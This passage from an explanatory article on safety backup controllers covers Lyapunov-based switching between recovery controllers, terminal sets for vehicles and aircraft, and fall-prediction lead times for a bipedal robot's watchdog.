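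Adhikary and Dey design several backup controllers that run at different rates, and allow only switches that preserve a required rate of recovery. They measure recovery with a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the error that has to decrease. For the error to shrink to about 2% of its initial value within 40 periods, a quadratic Lyapunov function has to fall by roughly 18% per period. A slower backup may also be safe, but it would delay the machine's return to its task and could miss the recovery deadline.

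### Machines that can't simply stop

A vehicle can keep moving within a terminal set. An aircraft could circle in clear airspace if it had enough fuel for the expected recovery time, and the highway car in Kim and colleagues' simulation continued driving in another lane. The designer has to show that the backup can reach this motion and maintain it with the actuators and sensors that still work. If a faulty state estimate caused the original failure, switching to a controller that relies on the same estimate may not help.

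A walking robot may need to take another step before it can stand. *Standing Tall* (2025) tested a fall-prediction algorithm on a real bipedal robot, with a recovery controller active to prevent damage. The algorithm predicted falls an average of 1.04 s ahead, about 1,000 periods of the robot's 1 kHz controller. That average is not enough to design a watchdog, because if a recovery step takes 0.6 s, every warning has to come at least 0.6 s before the last moment at which that step can prevent the fall.
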